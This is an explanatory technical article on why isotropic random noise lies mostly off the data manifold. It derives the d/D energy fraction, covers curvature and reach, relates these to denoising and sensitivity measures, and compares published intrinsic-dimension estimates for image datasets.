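# Why random noise points mostly off the data manifold, and what that means for measuring a network's sensitivity

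## What does it mean for a perturbation to lie along the data manifold or across it?

The data manifold is a low-dimensional surface on or near which researchers suppose real data lie, within the much larger space of all inputs a model could accept. A perturbation is a change, usually a small one, to a single input. Researchers use perturbations to find out how sensitive a neural network is. They add random noise to a photograph and measure how much the network's output changes, or they search for the smallest change that makes the network give a different answer. A perturbation can run along the data manifold, toward other plausible inputs, or across it, toward inputs that resemble no real data. Most perturbations do some of both, and simple geometry can show how much of each.

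### Inputs as points, data as a surface

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A 28×28 greyscale scan of a handwritten digit has 784 entries, one brightness value per pixel, and a 32×32 colour image has 3,072, three per pixel. If the entries are treated as coordinates, each image is a point in a D-dimensional space, where D is the number of entries, called the input dimension or ambient dimension. Every possible combination of pixel values is a point in this space, and nearly all of them look like static.

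Someone could shift a scanned "3" sideways, shift it up or down, turn it, or write it with a thicker pen. Four numbers describe all the resulting pictures, which form a four-dimensional surface inside the 784-dimensional space. A small change in any of the four numbers gives another "3" and alters many pixels together in a fixed pattern. A shift to the right, for example, changes the pixels along one edge of each stroke one way and those along the other edge the opposite way. If each pixel can change independently, there are 784 directions, and almost any mixture of them gives a speckled "3" that no pen would produce. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving the surface. Here d = 4, and the full space has dimension D = 784.

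The data manifold is curved. Simard, LeCun and Denker (1992) drew the path that a "3" traces through pixel space as it rotates. They also pointed out that if the digit slides vertically upward, the middle pixel of the top row goes from black to white three times, which can't happen along a straight line in pixel space.

Nobody can list the factors of variation in real photographs, so researchers who need a known d build datasets from factors they choose. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses dSprites, which contains 64×64 images of a square, an ellipse or a heart that vary in scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The images have D = 4,096 pixels, and each of the three shapes has its own surface of dimension d = 4.

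According to the manifold hypothesis, ordinary data have this structure too. The survey *Manifold learning* (2023) states the hypothesis formally as data coming from a distribution supported on, or close to, a d-dimensional manifold in D-dimensional space. A manifold is a surface of any dimension that looks flat if you zoom in far enough on any point. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) gives the example of a solid object seen under changing light and from changing camera positions, and attributes the low dimension to constraints that physical laws impose.

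Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, repeat two arguments for the manifold hypothesis that Goodfellow and colleagues made in 2016. The first is that each natural image has close neighbours that one can reach by transformations such as a change of brightness or contrast. This establishes that some directions lead to other images, but it puts no limit on how many. The second is that pixels drawn at random hardly ever form a meaningful picture. This shows that images are rare in pixel space, but a scatter of small 784-dimensional blobs would be rare as well. Pope and colleagues call the hypothesis controversial, even though they estimate d at only 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 150,528 numbers per image.

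*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) still describes the manifold hypothesis as debated. It also cites evidence that many image datasets fit a union of separate manifolds, roughly one per class and each with its own dimension d, better than a single manifold. Whether there is one manifold or several matters little for sensitivity at one data point, since only the piece of surface through that point counts.

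### Splitting a perturbation in two

The tangent space at a point x on the manifold is the set of directions in which a path along the manifold can leave x. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) defines it as the set of velocities at x of all smooth curves that stay on the manifold and pass through x. The tangent space is flat and has d dimensions. The normal space contains every direction perpendicular to it and has the remaining D−d dimensions, or 780 for the digit.

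A tangent direction is easy to compute if the transformation is known. For rotation, subtracting the original image from a copy rotated by a very small angle, then dividing by the angle, gives 784 numbers that closely approximate the tangent vector. Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991) used such vectors to control how a network responds to chosen transformations without constraining its response in other directions.

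The tangent and normal spaces together fill the whole input space. Any perturbation v therefore splits in exactly one way into a part in each:

$$v = P_T v + P_N v$$

Here $P_T$ is the orthogonal projection onto the tangent space and $P_N$ the orthogonal projection onto the normal space. To calculate them, choose d tangent vectors $u_1, \dots, u_d$ of length one that are perpendicular to each other. Then

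$$P_T v = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (u_i \cdot v)\, u_i, \qquad P_N v = v - P_T v.$$

The tangent and normal parts of a perturbation $v$ are perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem gives $\|v\|^2 = \|P_T v\|^2 + \|P_N v\|^2$. The squared length of a perturbation is its energy. The energies of the two parts add up to the total, though their lengths generally do not, so we can measure what fraction of the energy is tangent.

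For example, the unit circle in the xy-plane of three-dimensional space has d = 1 and D = 3. At the point (0.6, 0.8, 0), the only tangent direction, up to sign, is u = (−0.8, 0.6, 0). A perturbation v = (−1, 2, 2) at that point has length 3 and energy 9.

- The product u · v is 0.8 + 1.2 + 0 = 2.
- The tangent part is 2u = (−1.6, 1.2, 0), with energy 4.
- The normal part is v − 2u = (0.6, 0.8, 2), with energy 5.

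So four ninths of this perturbation's energy lies along the circle. For v = (0, 0, 3) the fraction would be zero.

The normal part in the example combines two different movements: (0.6, 0.8, 0) points straight out from the centre, and (0, 0, 2) points out of the circle's plane. For this reason, *Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement* (2026) uses a three-way split: the tangent part, the outward movement, which it calls "gain", and the rest of the normal part. For an image, the equivalent of gain is multiplying every pixel value by the same factor, which changes the contrast. This change leaves the manifold if every digit in the dataset has the same contrast, but it is a tangent direction if each digit appears at many contrasts. Whether a perturbation lies along the manifold or across it therefore depends on how the data vary, so a single image isn't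 enough to tell.

The split between tangent and normal directions is reliable only for small perturbations. A step of 0.1 in the tangent direction ends only 0.005 away from the unit circle, but a step of 2 ends 1.24 away. Large normal steps can mislead too. A step of 2 straight inward from (0.6, 0.8, 0) crosses the centre and lands on the opposite side of the circle. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make this second point more generally: a flatter manifold leaves room for larger normal noise before it meets the surface somewhere else. They expect image manifolds to be quite smooth, but the pixel that swings from black to white three times is a reason not to rely on that smoothness for perturbations as large as a shift across several pixels.

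### Random noise, the Jacobian and the worst case

The usual random perturbation, $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$, adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate. Its probability density depends only on the length of $\varepsilon$, so the noise is isotropic, meaning that all directions are equally likely regardless of the manifold's shape.

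The network is a function f whose i-th output $f_i$ might be the probability it assigns to class i. Its input Jacobian J at a point x is the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial f_i / \partial x_j$, with one row per output and one column per input coordinate. For a classifier with ten digit classes and 784 input pixels, J is a 10×784 matrix. A small perturbation ε changes the output by approximately Jε.

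The Frobenius norm condenses this table into one number, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}$$

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, show why it measures average sensitivity. Square the change Jε and average over the noise. Terms that multiply the noise on two different coordinates average to zero, because the coordinates are independent, and each remaining squared entry picks up a factor σ². The result is

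$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x)\|^2 \approx \sigma^2 \|J\|_F^2.$$

They compute J from the class probabilities rather than from the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, because the norm for the raw scores predicted performance on test data less well in their experiments.

An average over all directions hides which directions produced the response. In the circle example, suppose two single-output functions have Jacobians J = (−4, 3, 0) and J = (0, 0, 5) at the point (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both Jacobians have Frobenius norm 5, and under noise with σ = 0.1 both functions have a mean squared change of 0.25, even though the first responds only to movement along the circle and the second responds only to movement out of the circle's plane.

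A network's decision is the class with the largest output. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation of an input x as the shortest vector r that changes the decision when added to x. The decision boundary consists of the inputs where two classes tie for the largest output, so the length of r is the distance from x to the nearest point on the boundary. Finding r requires a search with full knowledge of the network. For random noise, Fawzi and colleagues draw a direction uniformly at random and measure how far one must move from x along that line, forward or backward, before the decision changes. Both quantities are distances to a change of label, whereas the Jacobian describes only the immediate surroundings of x and can be small even when x lies close to a boundary.

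### The point of measurement and the direction of measurement

Papers on sensitivity use "on the manifold" in two senses, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

When Novak and colleagues discuss sensitivity on and off the data manifold, they are referring to where the input point lies. They trained a network on handwritten digits and computed its Jacobian norm along three closed loops in input space. The first was a random ellipse, which almost certainly passes nowhere near real data. The second passed through three training digits of different classes, and the blends between them don't look like real digits. The third passed through three digits of the same class, where the blends stay closer to real handwriting. The network was much less sensitive near the training digits than away from them. At every point, however, they measured the full Frobenius norm, which averages over all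 D directions. The experiment therefore compares sensitivity at different points, but doesn't show how the network responds to movement along the manifold at any of them.

Srinivas and colleagues define the terms by the direction of the noise. At a fixed point x on the manifold, they call a noise vector on-manifold if it lies in the tangent space, and off-manifold if its projection onto the tangent space is zero. They call a network "off-manifold robust" if its mean squared response to the normal part of the noise is small compared with its response to the full noise. A typical draw of isotropic noise is neither on-manifold nor off-manifold, because it has both a tangent and a normal part.

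"On the manifold" can describe the point where sensitivity is measured or the direction of the perturbation, and the two senses can lead to opposite conclusions. At a clean scan of a "3", which is a point on the manifold, a network might hardly react to speckle but change its output sharply when the digit turns a little. Someone who averaged over all directions there could report that the network is robust "on the manifold", while someone who rotated the digit could report the opposite, even though they agree on the facts. At a point off the manifold, such as a blend of a "3" and an "8", the directional sense does not apply directly, because tangent directions exist only at points on the manifold. One can instead use the tangent directions at the nearest point on the manifold, provided there is a single nearest point. The centre of a circle, for example, has no single nearest point on the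 circle, because every point on it is equally close.

### The fraction d/D

At a point on the manifold, isotropic noise has on average a fraction d/D of its energy in the tangent directions and the remaining (D−d)/D in the normal directions. For dSprites, d/D is 4/4,096, or about 0.1%. Gaussian noise is therefore almost perpendicular to the manifold with high probability, as Jacobsen and colleagues note.

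How to interpret three common measurements depends on this fraction. The first is robustness to random noise, which researchers measure by adding noise to test inputs and recording how often the network's decision stays the same. The second is the correlation that Novak and colleagues found between a small Jacobian norm at test points and good generalization, which is good performance on data the network did not see in training. The norm is itself an average over isotropic noise, even when no noise is added. The third is the gap that Fawzi and colleagues studied between the length of random noise that changes a network's decision and the much shorter length of a worst-case perturbation that does the same.

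## How much of a random perturbation lies along the manifold?

On average, a fraction d/D of the noise's squared length is tangent to the manifold, because isotropic noise has the same variance in all D directions and only d of them are tangent. The full calculation also gives the spread around that average. Whether the tangent part of the noise amounts to a real step along the manifold depends on how the manifold curves.

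### Why the average is d/D

Let ε ~ N(0, σ²I) be noise added to a point x on the manifold. We can describe ε using any set of perpendicular axes, not only the pixel axes. Let $u_1, \dots, u_D$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where the first d span the tangent space at x and the remaining D−d span the normal space. The component of the noise along $u_i$ is $g_i = u_i \cdot \varepsilon$.

Each $g_i$ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian with mean zero. The covariance of two components is

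$$\mathbb{E}[g_i g_j] = \sigma^2\, u_i \cdot u_j,$$

which equals σ² if i = j and zero otherwise. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. In the new axes, then, the noise looks just as it did in pixel coordinates: D independent draws with standard deviation σ. The tangent energy is the sum of the first d squares and the normal energy is the sum of the rest:

$$\|P_T\varepsilon\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i^2 \sim \sigma^2 \chi^2_d, \qquad \|P_N\varepsilon\|^2 = \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} g_i^2 \sim \sigma^2 \chi^2_{D-d}.$$

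Here $\chi^2_k$ is the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of k squared independent standard Gaussians. It has mean k and variance 2k, so the expected tangent energy is σ²d and the expected normal energy is σ²(D−d).

The noise has an average squared component of σ² along each direction, whether tangent or normal. The normal part is larger only because there are more normal directions.

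The average of a ratio can differ from the ratio of the averages, so the mean of the tangent fraction $F = \|P_T\varepsilon\|^2 / \|\varepsilon\|^2$ needs a separate derivation. The D numbers $g_i^2/\|\varepsilon\|^2$ add up to one and by symmetry have the same mean, so each mean is 1/D. F is the sum of d of them, so its mean is exactly d/D. This argument holds for any isotropic noise, including the uniformly random directions that Fawzi and colleagues use, and not only for Gaussian noise.

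The result requires isotropic noise. For noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the expected total energy is the trace of Σ and the expected tangent energy is the trace of $P_T\Sigma$, so the tangent share can be anywhere from 0 to 1. For example, if a dataset contains each picture at many brightness levels, noise that adds the same random number to every pixel is entirely tangent. Clipping noisy pixels back into the valid range also breaks isotropy, because at a black pixel it removes every negative change.

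### How far a single draw strays from the average

The ratio of one chi-squared variable to the sum of itself and another, independent one follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Here

$$F \sim \mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\frac{d}{2}, \frac{D-d}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[F] = \frac{d}{D}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(F) = \frac{2d(D-d)}{D^2(D+2)}.$$

In few dimensions, the value of F for a single draw can be far from the average. For the unit circle in three-dimensional space, F has mean d/D = 1/3 and standard deviation 0.30. The perturbation (−1, 2, 2) has four ninths of its energy along the circle, which is not unusual, since one random direction in three has at least that much.

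In many dimensions F is nearly always small, but it can still vary a lot relative to its own mean. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(D-d)}{d(D+2)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}} \quad \text{when } D \gg d.$$

The relative spread thus depends almost entirely on d. For dSprites, where d = 4, it is about 71%. A 32×32 colour image has D = 3,072. If d = 26, which is similar to what Pope and colleagues estimated for photographs, the mean fraction is 0.85%, the relative spread is about 28%, and about 95% of draws fall between 0.45% and 1.36%.

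A lemma that Dasgupta and Gupta published in 2003 bounds the chance of a large deviation without requiring the exact distribution. Fawzi and colleagues use it in their appendix. In terms of d and D, it reads

$$P\!\left(F \le \beta\frac{d}{D}\right) \le \exp\!\left(\frac{d}{2}(1-\beta+\ln\beta)\right) \quad \text{for } \beta < 1,$$

and the same expression bounds $P(F \ge \beta d/D)$ for β > 1. The exponent is negative whenever β differs from 1, so the probability of missing the mean by a given factor falls exponentially in d. For d = 26, the chance that the tangent fraction is at least double its mean is at most 1.9%, and the chance that it is at most half its mean is at most 8.1%. The Beta distribution gives smaller values, about 0.2% and 1.6%.

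Fawzi and colleagues turn the lemma into a two-sided guarantee whose multipliers depend on d and the accepted risk of failure, but not on D. With d = 26 and a 10% risk, the bounds on the tangent fraction are 0.30% and 1.62%. They apply the guarantee to a fixed vector and a random subspace to compare random with worst-case perturbations. Here the vector is random and the tangent space is fixed, but the fraction has the same distribution because a rotation turns one case into the other.

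### Energy and length

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has σ = 0.1 on each of the 3,072 coordinates. With d = 26, the typical sizes are:

- total noise: energy 30.72, length 5.54
- normal part: energy 30.46, length 5.52
- tangent part: energy 0.26, length 0.51

The tangent part has 0.85% of the energy but 9.2% of the length, because length is the square root of energy. The energy fraction is d/D and the length fraction is √(d/D), and here they differ by a factor of about eleven. A statement that "1% of the noise" lies along the manifold is ambiguous unless it specifies energy or length.

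The angle between the noise and the tangent space has cosine √F. It is about 85° at the mean fraction and between 83° and 86° for 95% of draws, which is what people mean when they call random noise nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The tangent part can still matter. Its length of 0.51, spread over all 3,072 coordinates, is a typical change of 0.009 per coordinate. Changes that small would be invisible as speckle, but these are coordinated, like those from a small rotation or a shift in lighting.

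Permenter and Yuan (2023) give the corresponding guarantee for lengths in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*. The tangent length lies within σt of σ√d, and the normal length within σt of σ√(D−d), with a probability that rapidly approaches one as t grows. In the example, each length has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is 14% of the tangent length but 1.3% of the normal length.

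An experimenter can isolate the tangent part of the noise by projecting it onto the tangent space. Jacobsen and colleagues note that the projected noise has the distribution N(0, σ²P_T), so it is isotropic within that space. They also test "geodesic" noise, which bends the same random step to follow the curved manifold.

### Fixed noise per coordinate or fixed total length

Researchers scale random noise in two ways. Some fix σ, the noise on each coordinate, as in the formula that links the Jacobian's Frobenius norm to the mean squared response. Others, like Fawzi and colleagues, draw a random direction and fix the total length r. The tangent fraction is d/D either way. With σ fixed, the tangent part has length σ√d regardless of D, but with r fixed, its length is r√(d/D), which shrinks as D grows.

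For d = 26, the numbers are:

| D | Mean tangent fraction | Total length at σ = 0.1 | Tangent length at σ = 0.1 | Tangent length at r = 5.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.85% | 5.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 12,288 | 0.21% | 11.1 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 150,528 | 0.017% | 38.8 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The tangent fraction can therefore fall while the tangent displacement stays constant. For example, padding every 32×32 image with a black border to 64×64 raises D from 3,072 to 12,288 and cuts the fraction to a quarter of its former value. The padding adds only normal directions, so the manifold is unchanged and noise with σ = 0.1 moves a point along it exactly as far as before.

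Raising the resolution by replacing each pixel with a 2×2 block of copies also increases D to 12,288, but it doubles every distance between two images, because each pixel difference now occurs four times. The tangent part of the noise still has length 0.51, but that length now corresponds to half as much rotation or half as large a change in lighting. Real high-resolution photographs contain new detail as well as more pixels, so they fall between padding and copying. Comparing noise levels across datasets by σ alone, or by d/D alone, can therefore mislead.

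### Curvature and the reach

The results so far concern the flat tangent space at x. They hold for every σ and for a manifold of any shape, because they only divide a vector into two parts. If the manifold is curved, however, the normal part's length may not equal the distance from the noisy point x + ε to the manifold, and the tangent part's length may not equal the distance from x to the point on the manifold nearest x + ε. Both equalities fail for a normal step like the one that crossed the circle and landed on its far side.

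The usual safeguard is to compare the size of the noise with the manifold's reach τ, the largest distance such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. *Deep Nonparametric Estimation of Intrinsic Data Structures by Chart Autoencoders* (Liu, Havrilla and colleagues, 2023) notes that a plane has infinite reach and a sphere of radius r has reach r, the distance to its centre. Tight bends make the reach small, and so do separate pieces of the manifold that lie close together, because a point midway between two pieces may have a nearest point on each.

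If σ√(D−d) is below the reach, with a small margin for random variation, the normal part of the noise doesn't change which point on the manifold is nearest, however long it is compared with the tangent part. This follows from Herbert Federer's 1959 proof that if w is a normal vector at x and is shorter than the reach, then x is the nearest point on the manifold to x + w.

The tangent part then has to be added. Permenter and Yuan use the fact that, among points within a distance h < τ of the manifold, moving to the nearest point on it stretches distances by at most a factor τ/(τ−h). The nearest point to x + ε therefore lies within

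$$\frac{\tau}{\tau-\|\varepsilon\|}\,\|P_T\varepsilon\|$$

of x. This step requires the whole noise vector to be shorter than the reach, not just its normal part, but in the example the two lengths are 5.54 and 5.52. If τ were 11, the factor would be about 2 and the nearest point would move by at most about 1.0. If τ were 6, the factor would be 13 and the bound would exceed the length of the noise, so it would be useless. Liu and colleagues describe the same trouble for points whose distance from the manifold is close to the reach: a small further perturbation can make the nearest point jump to somewhere else entirely.

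### Near-orthogonality in the theory of denoising

Theorists of diffusion models use the geometry of random noise to explain how these models work. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and applying a denoiser many times. The denoiser is a network that learns to estimate the noise in a noisy image. Permenter and Yuan observe that if most of the noise is normal, then the nearest manifold point to a noisy image is close to the original clean image. Recovering the clean image is then nearly the same task as projecting onto the manifold. Informally, their result is that when D is much larger than d and σ√D is below roughly the reach, then with high probability

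$$\|\mathrm{proj}(x+\varepsilon) - x\| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{D}}\;\mathrm{dist}(x+\varepsilon), \qquad \mathrm{dist}(x+\varepsilon) \approx \sigma\sqrt{D},$$

where proj is the nearest point on the manifold, dist is the distance to it, and the symbol ≲ hides constants. The factor √(d/D) is the length ratio, about 9% in the example.

*Improving Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems using Manifold Constraints*, by Chung, Sim and colleagues, considers diffusion models that multiply the clean image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ at step t, which shrinks it, and add noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion* (2024) reports their result that the noisy images concentrate at a distance $\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)(D-d)}$ from the shrunken manifold. This is the σ√(D−d) above, with σ equal to $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$.

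*Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion* also incorrectly gives the set of points at that distance dimension D−d. The set has dimension D−1, because fixing the distance to a surface imposes only one condition. For example, the points at distance 0.1 from a sphere in three-dimensional space form two more spheres, which are two-dimensional, although D−d is 1. *Conditioning Generative Latent Optimization for Sparse-View CT Image Reconstruction* (2023) says that the work by Chung and colleagues assumes the manifold is locally linear. If the proof of the concentration result relies on that assumption, the result does not account for curvature.

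On an exactly flat manifold, the calculation needs no approximation. *Denoising as Projection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the denoiser with the smallest mean squared error for Gaussian data on a d-dimensional flat subspace. It removes the normal part of a noisy input and multiplies the coordinate along each principal direction of the data by λ/(λ+σ²), where λ and σ² are the variances of the data and the noise in that direction. The normal part is all noise, because clean data have none. The tangent coordinates mix noise with real variation, and the two can't be separated, so the denoiser only shrinks those coordinates.

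Liu and colleagues show the same asymmetry on curved surfaces. They study chart autoencoders, networks that compress each input to a few coordinates on one of several overlapping local maps and then reconstruct it. They prove that when the noise is purely normal and shorter than the reach, the reconstruction error goes to zero as the number of training examples grows. Tangent noise adds a term to their error bound, proportional to the mean tangent energy, that more data do not remove, because a noisy point with a tangent component could have come from many clean points. They tested this on a two-dimensional surface placed in spaces of 3, 5 and 10 dimensions. With normal noise, the smallest error came close to that of a network trained on clean data, but with Gaussian noise the error levelled off well above that. Even in 10 dimensions, Gaussian noise has a fifth of its energy in the tangent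 directions, so the experiment shows the effect of tangent noise but doesn't test Gaussian noise that is nearly perpendicular to the surface.

### Noise longer than the reach

Diffusion models also use noise far too large for the reach argument to apply. Permenter and Yuan say that, for most models in practice, σ√D starts at 50 to 100 times the diameter of the training set. For such noise they argue instead that, from very far away, any weighted average of the data approximates the nearest point with an error that is small relative to the distance. For noise levels between these two regimes, it matters whether the reach condition is necessary or only sufficient.

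The condition is not necessary, because it covers every normal direction, including the one that points at the centre of a bend, and random noise rarely has much of its length in that direction. For any fixed unit vector u, the product u · ε is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however large D is.

A unit circle in a plane inside 3,072-dimensional space has a reach of 1. With σ = 0.1, the noise has length 5.54, so the condition fails by a wide margin. But only two components of the noise lie in the plane, one along the circle and one toward or away from its centre, and each is typically about 0.1 in size. The other 3,070 components add the same amount to the squared distance from the noisy point to every point on the circle, so they don't change which point is nearest. The nearest point moves by about 0.1 radians, or 6°. The noisy point would get past the centre only if the noise component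 in that direction were more than 1, which is ten standard deviations.

The same reasoning works for any shape. Let y be another point on the manifold, at distance L from x, and let u be the unit vector from x toward y. The noisy point is closer to y than to x if $\|x+\varepsilon-y\|^2 < \|\varepsilon\|^2$. Expanding the left side turns this into

$$u \cdot \varepsilon > \frac{L}{2}.$$

The probability equals the chance that a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than L/(2σ) standard deviations, so it does not depend on D. With L = 1 and σ = 0.1, it is about one in 3.5 million.

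A manifold contains many other points, and noise could move a picture nearer to any of them than to the original. A single bright pixel that can sit anywhere in an otherwise black 64×64 image gives 4,096 pictures, each at distance √2 from all the others. Each picture lights up a different pixel, so together they extend into all 4,096 dimensions. Noise with σ = 0.1 has length 6.4, far more than the set's reach of 0.71 (half the distance between two pictures), yet the chance that the noisy picture is nearer to any of the 4,095 other pictures than to the original is only about three in a billion. If several million pictures instead lay at distance 1 from the original, in different directions, we would expect at least one to be nearer. The separation needed to prevent this grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pictures. Permenter and Yuan's bound for a finite dataset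 also depends on the number of data points only through its logarithm.

They also checked that the ideal denoiser stays close to the projection onto the CIFAR-10 images (32×32 colour photographs) along 10,000 sampling runs. This evidence is limited because they measured the error relative to the distance from the dataset, so a large absolute error still counts as small at high noise. A finite set of images also has no tangent directions.

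On a smooth manifold, nearby points always compete, and this competition produces the tangent displacement. The manifold may also bend toward a different normal direction for each way of moving along it. The largest component of the noise along any of these normal directions grows roughly as σ√d. For random noise in the 32×32 example, the length to compare with the radius of the bends is therefore about 0.5, rather than the total noise length of 5.5. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. If the data fill a bounded convex region of a d-dimensional flat subspace, with a density that stays between two positive limits, the best denoiser differs from the projection by at most a constant times σ at every noise level. The constant depends on d and on the ratio of the two limits, but not on D. A convex region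 has infinite reach, so the theorem does not cover the effect of curvature, but it confirms that the total length of the noise need not matter.

The size of the noise in each direction still matters. On the unit circle with σ = 1, the noise component toward the centre carries the point past the centre in about one draw in six, whether D is 3 or 3,072. The nearest point on the circle is then on the half opposite the starting point.

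## How large is the along-manifold fraction for real data?

For colour photographs, most estimates of d/D are below 1%. For handwritten digits, they range from about 1% to almost 20%. D is known exactly, so all of this uncertainty comes from d.

### Published estimates

Pope and colleagues estimated d from the distances between neighbouring images, using 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours per image. Two later groups applied diffusion models to MNIST, the standard collection of 28×28 handwritten digits, and obtained much larger values. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) estimated d for each digit separately, while *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) estimated an average over all the digits.

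| Dataset | D | Method | d | d/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | nearest neighbours | 7–13 | 0.9–1.7% |
| MNIST | 784 | diffusion model, by digit | 66–152 | 8.4–19% |
| MNIST | 784 | diffusion model, average | about 130 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | nearest neighbours | 13–26 | 0.42–0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | three alternative methods | 7, 11, 96 | 0.23–3.1% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | nearest neighbours | 26–43 | 0.017–0.029% |

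The three alternative dimension estimates for CIFAR-10 also come from Pope and colleagues, who preferred their own method because the other methods did worse on synthetic images. One of those other methods estimated a dimension of 15 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, so the choice of method can change which dataset looks simpler.

The smaller estimates for MNIST are still in use despite the larger ones. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (Pottier, Lesueur and Thorin, 2026) lists MNIST at about 10 dimensions and cites earlier estimates of 10 to 15.

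### Estimating d from neighbours

In d dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. If the data are spread evenly around a point, doubling the radius takes in twice as many neighbours when d = 1 and 1,024 times as many when d = 10. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) that Pope and colleagues used turns this growth rate into a value for d. It takes the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ from an image to its k nearest neighbours, compares the largest distance with each of the others, and estimates 1/d as the average logarithm of these ratios:

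$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \frac{1}{k-1}\left(\ln\frac{r_k}{r_1} + \ln\frac{r_k}{r_2} + \dots + \ln\frac{r_k}{r_{k-1}}\right).$$

In two dimensions the neighbours lie at clearly different distances, but in 100 dimensions most are within a percent or two of the same distance.

The method works poorly when d is large, because even the nearest neighbours are then far away. Suppose 60,000 images, the size of MNIST's training set, are spread evenly through a ball around x. The closest one lies at roughly $60{,}000^{-1/d}$ of the ball's radius, which is a third of the radius for d = 10 and 90% for d = 100. Over such distances the manifold bends and the density of the data changes, and in practice the estimate comes out too low.

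Tests on data with known d confirm this. Stanczuk and colleagues built two sets of synthetic images with d = 100, and the MLE estimates were between 34 and 40. Pope and colleagues ran a similar test with an image generator that turns 128 random numbers into a picture of a dog. When they let 8 of the numbers vary and fixed the rest, the estimate was between 6 and 12, depending on k. As they let more vary, the estimate stopped rising at about 20 to 32, even with all 128 free. The true dimension might be less than 128, because different numbers could have overlapping effects on the picture. Such overlap can't explain the result of their other test, in which they added noise with 2,560 independent components to CIFAR-10. The noisy data have at least 2,560 dimensions, but the estimates were 136 to 197.

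Pope and colleagues' estimates for photographs are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Their ImageNet estimates of 26 to 43 are not far above where the estimates for generated dog images leveled off, although ImageNet has many more images than the 10,000 used in that test.

### Estimating d from a diffusion model

A good denoiser moves a slightly noisy image in an almost purely normal direction, so we can use it to count the normal directions. Stanczuk and colleagues make 4D noisy copies of one image, record the direction in which the model would move each copy, and count the dimensions these directions span. This count estimates D−d, and subtracting it from D gives an estimate of d. On their two sets of synthetic images with d = 100, the method gave 100 and 98.

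Kamkari and colleagues estimate d from the density of the noisy data at x. For small σ, the logarithm of this density changes with log σ at a rate of d−D, because noise spreads the data into D−d new directions. Their method needs only one noise level and is much faster, but on real images the estimate depends strongly on the architecture of the diffusion model. The MNIST average of 130 comes from a simple fully connected network. With the convolutional networks that generate better pictures, their automatic procedure for choosing the noise level did not give sensible values. They recommend the estimates for comparing the complexity of images, which does not require the estimates to equal d.

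The larger MNIST values have problems too. Stanczuk and colleagues tried several starting images for each digit and kept the highest estimate, which pushes the result upward. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) follows their approach closely and reports the same value for the digit "1", 66, but reports 104 for "9" instead of their 152.

Stanczuk and colleagues have independent evidence that d is well above 13. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a fixed number of values and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 13 values and levelled off near their estimate of d, so 13 values were too few for these autoencoders to reproduce the images accurately. Some of the extra values may describe variation much smaller than a change of slant or pen width.

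### Eight estimates for one digit

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) compares eight methods on the 6,742 MNIST images of the digit "1". Seven methods give estimates of the intrinsic dimension d between 7.9 and 15.4. The eighth, CA-PCA, which finds the main directions of variation among an image's neighbours and corrects for curvature, gives 84.7. The estimates of the fraction d/D for this single digit therefore range from 1% to 11%.

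The agreement among the seven estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the methods use distances between data points and tend to underestimate large d, as Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found on synthetic surfaces. They took one of the seven values from earlier papers because, when they ran that method on real data, the results were far above the expected range and often close to D. The range they treat as plausible for this digit, 8 to 11, is itself based on estimates.

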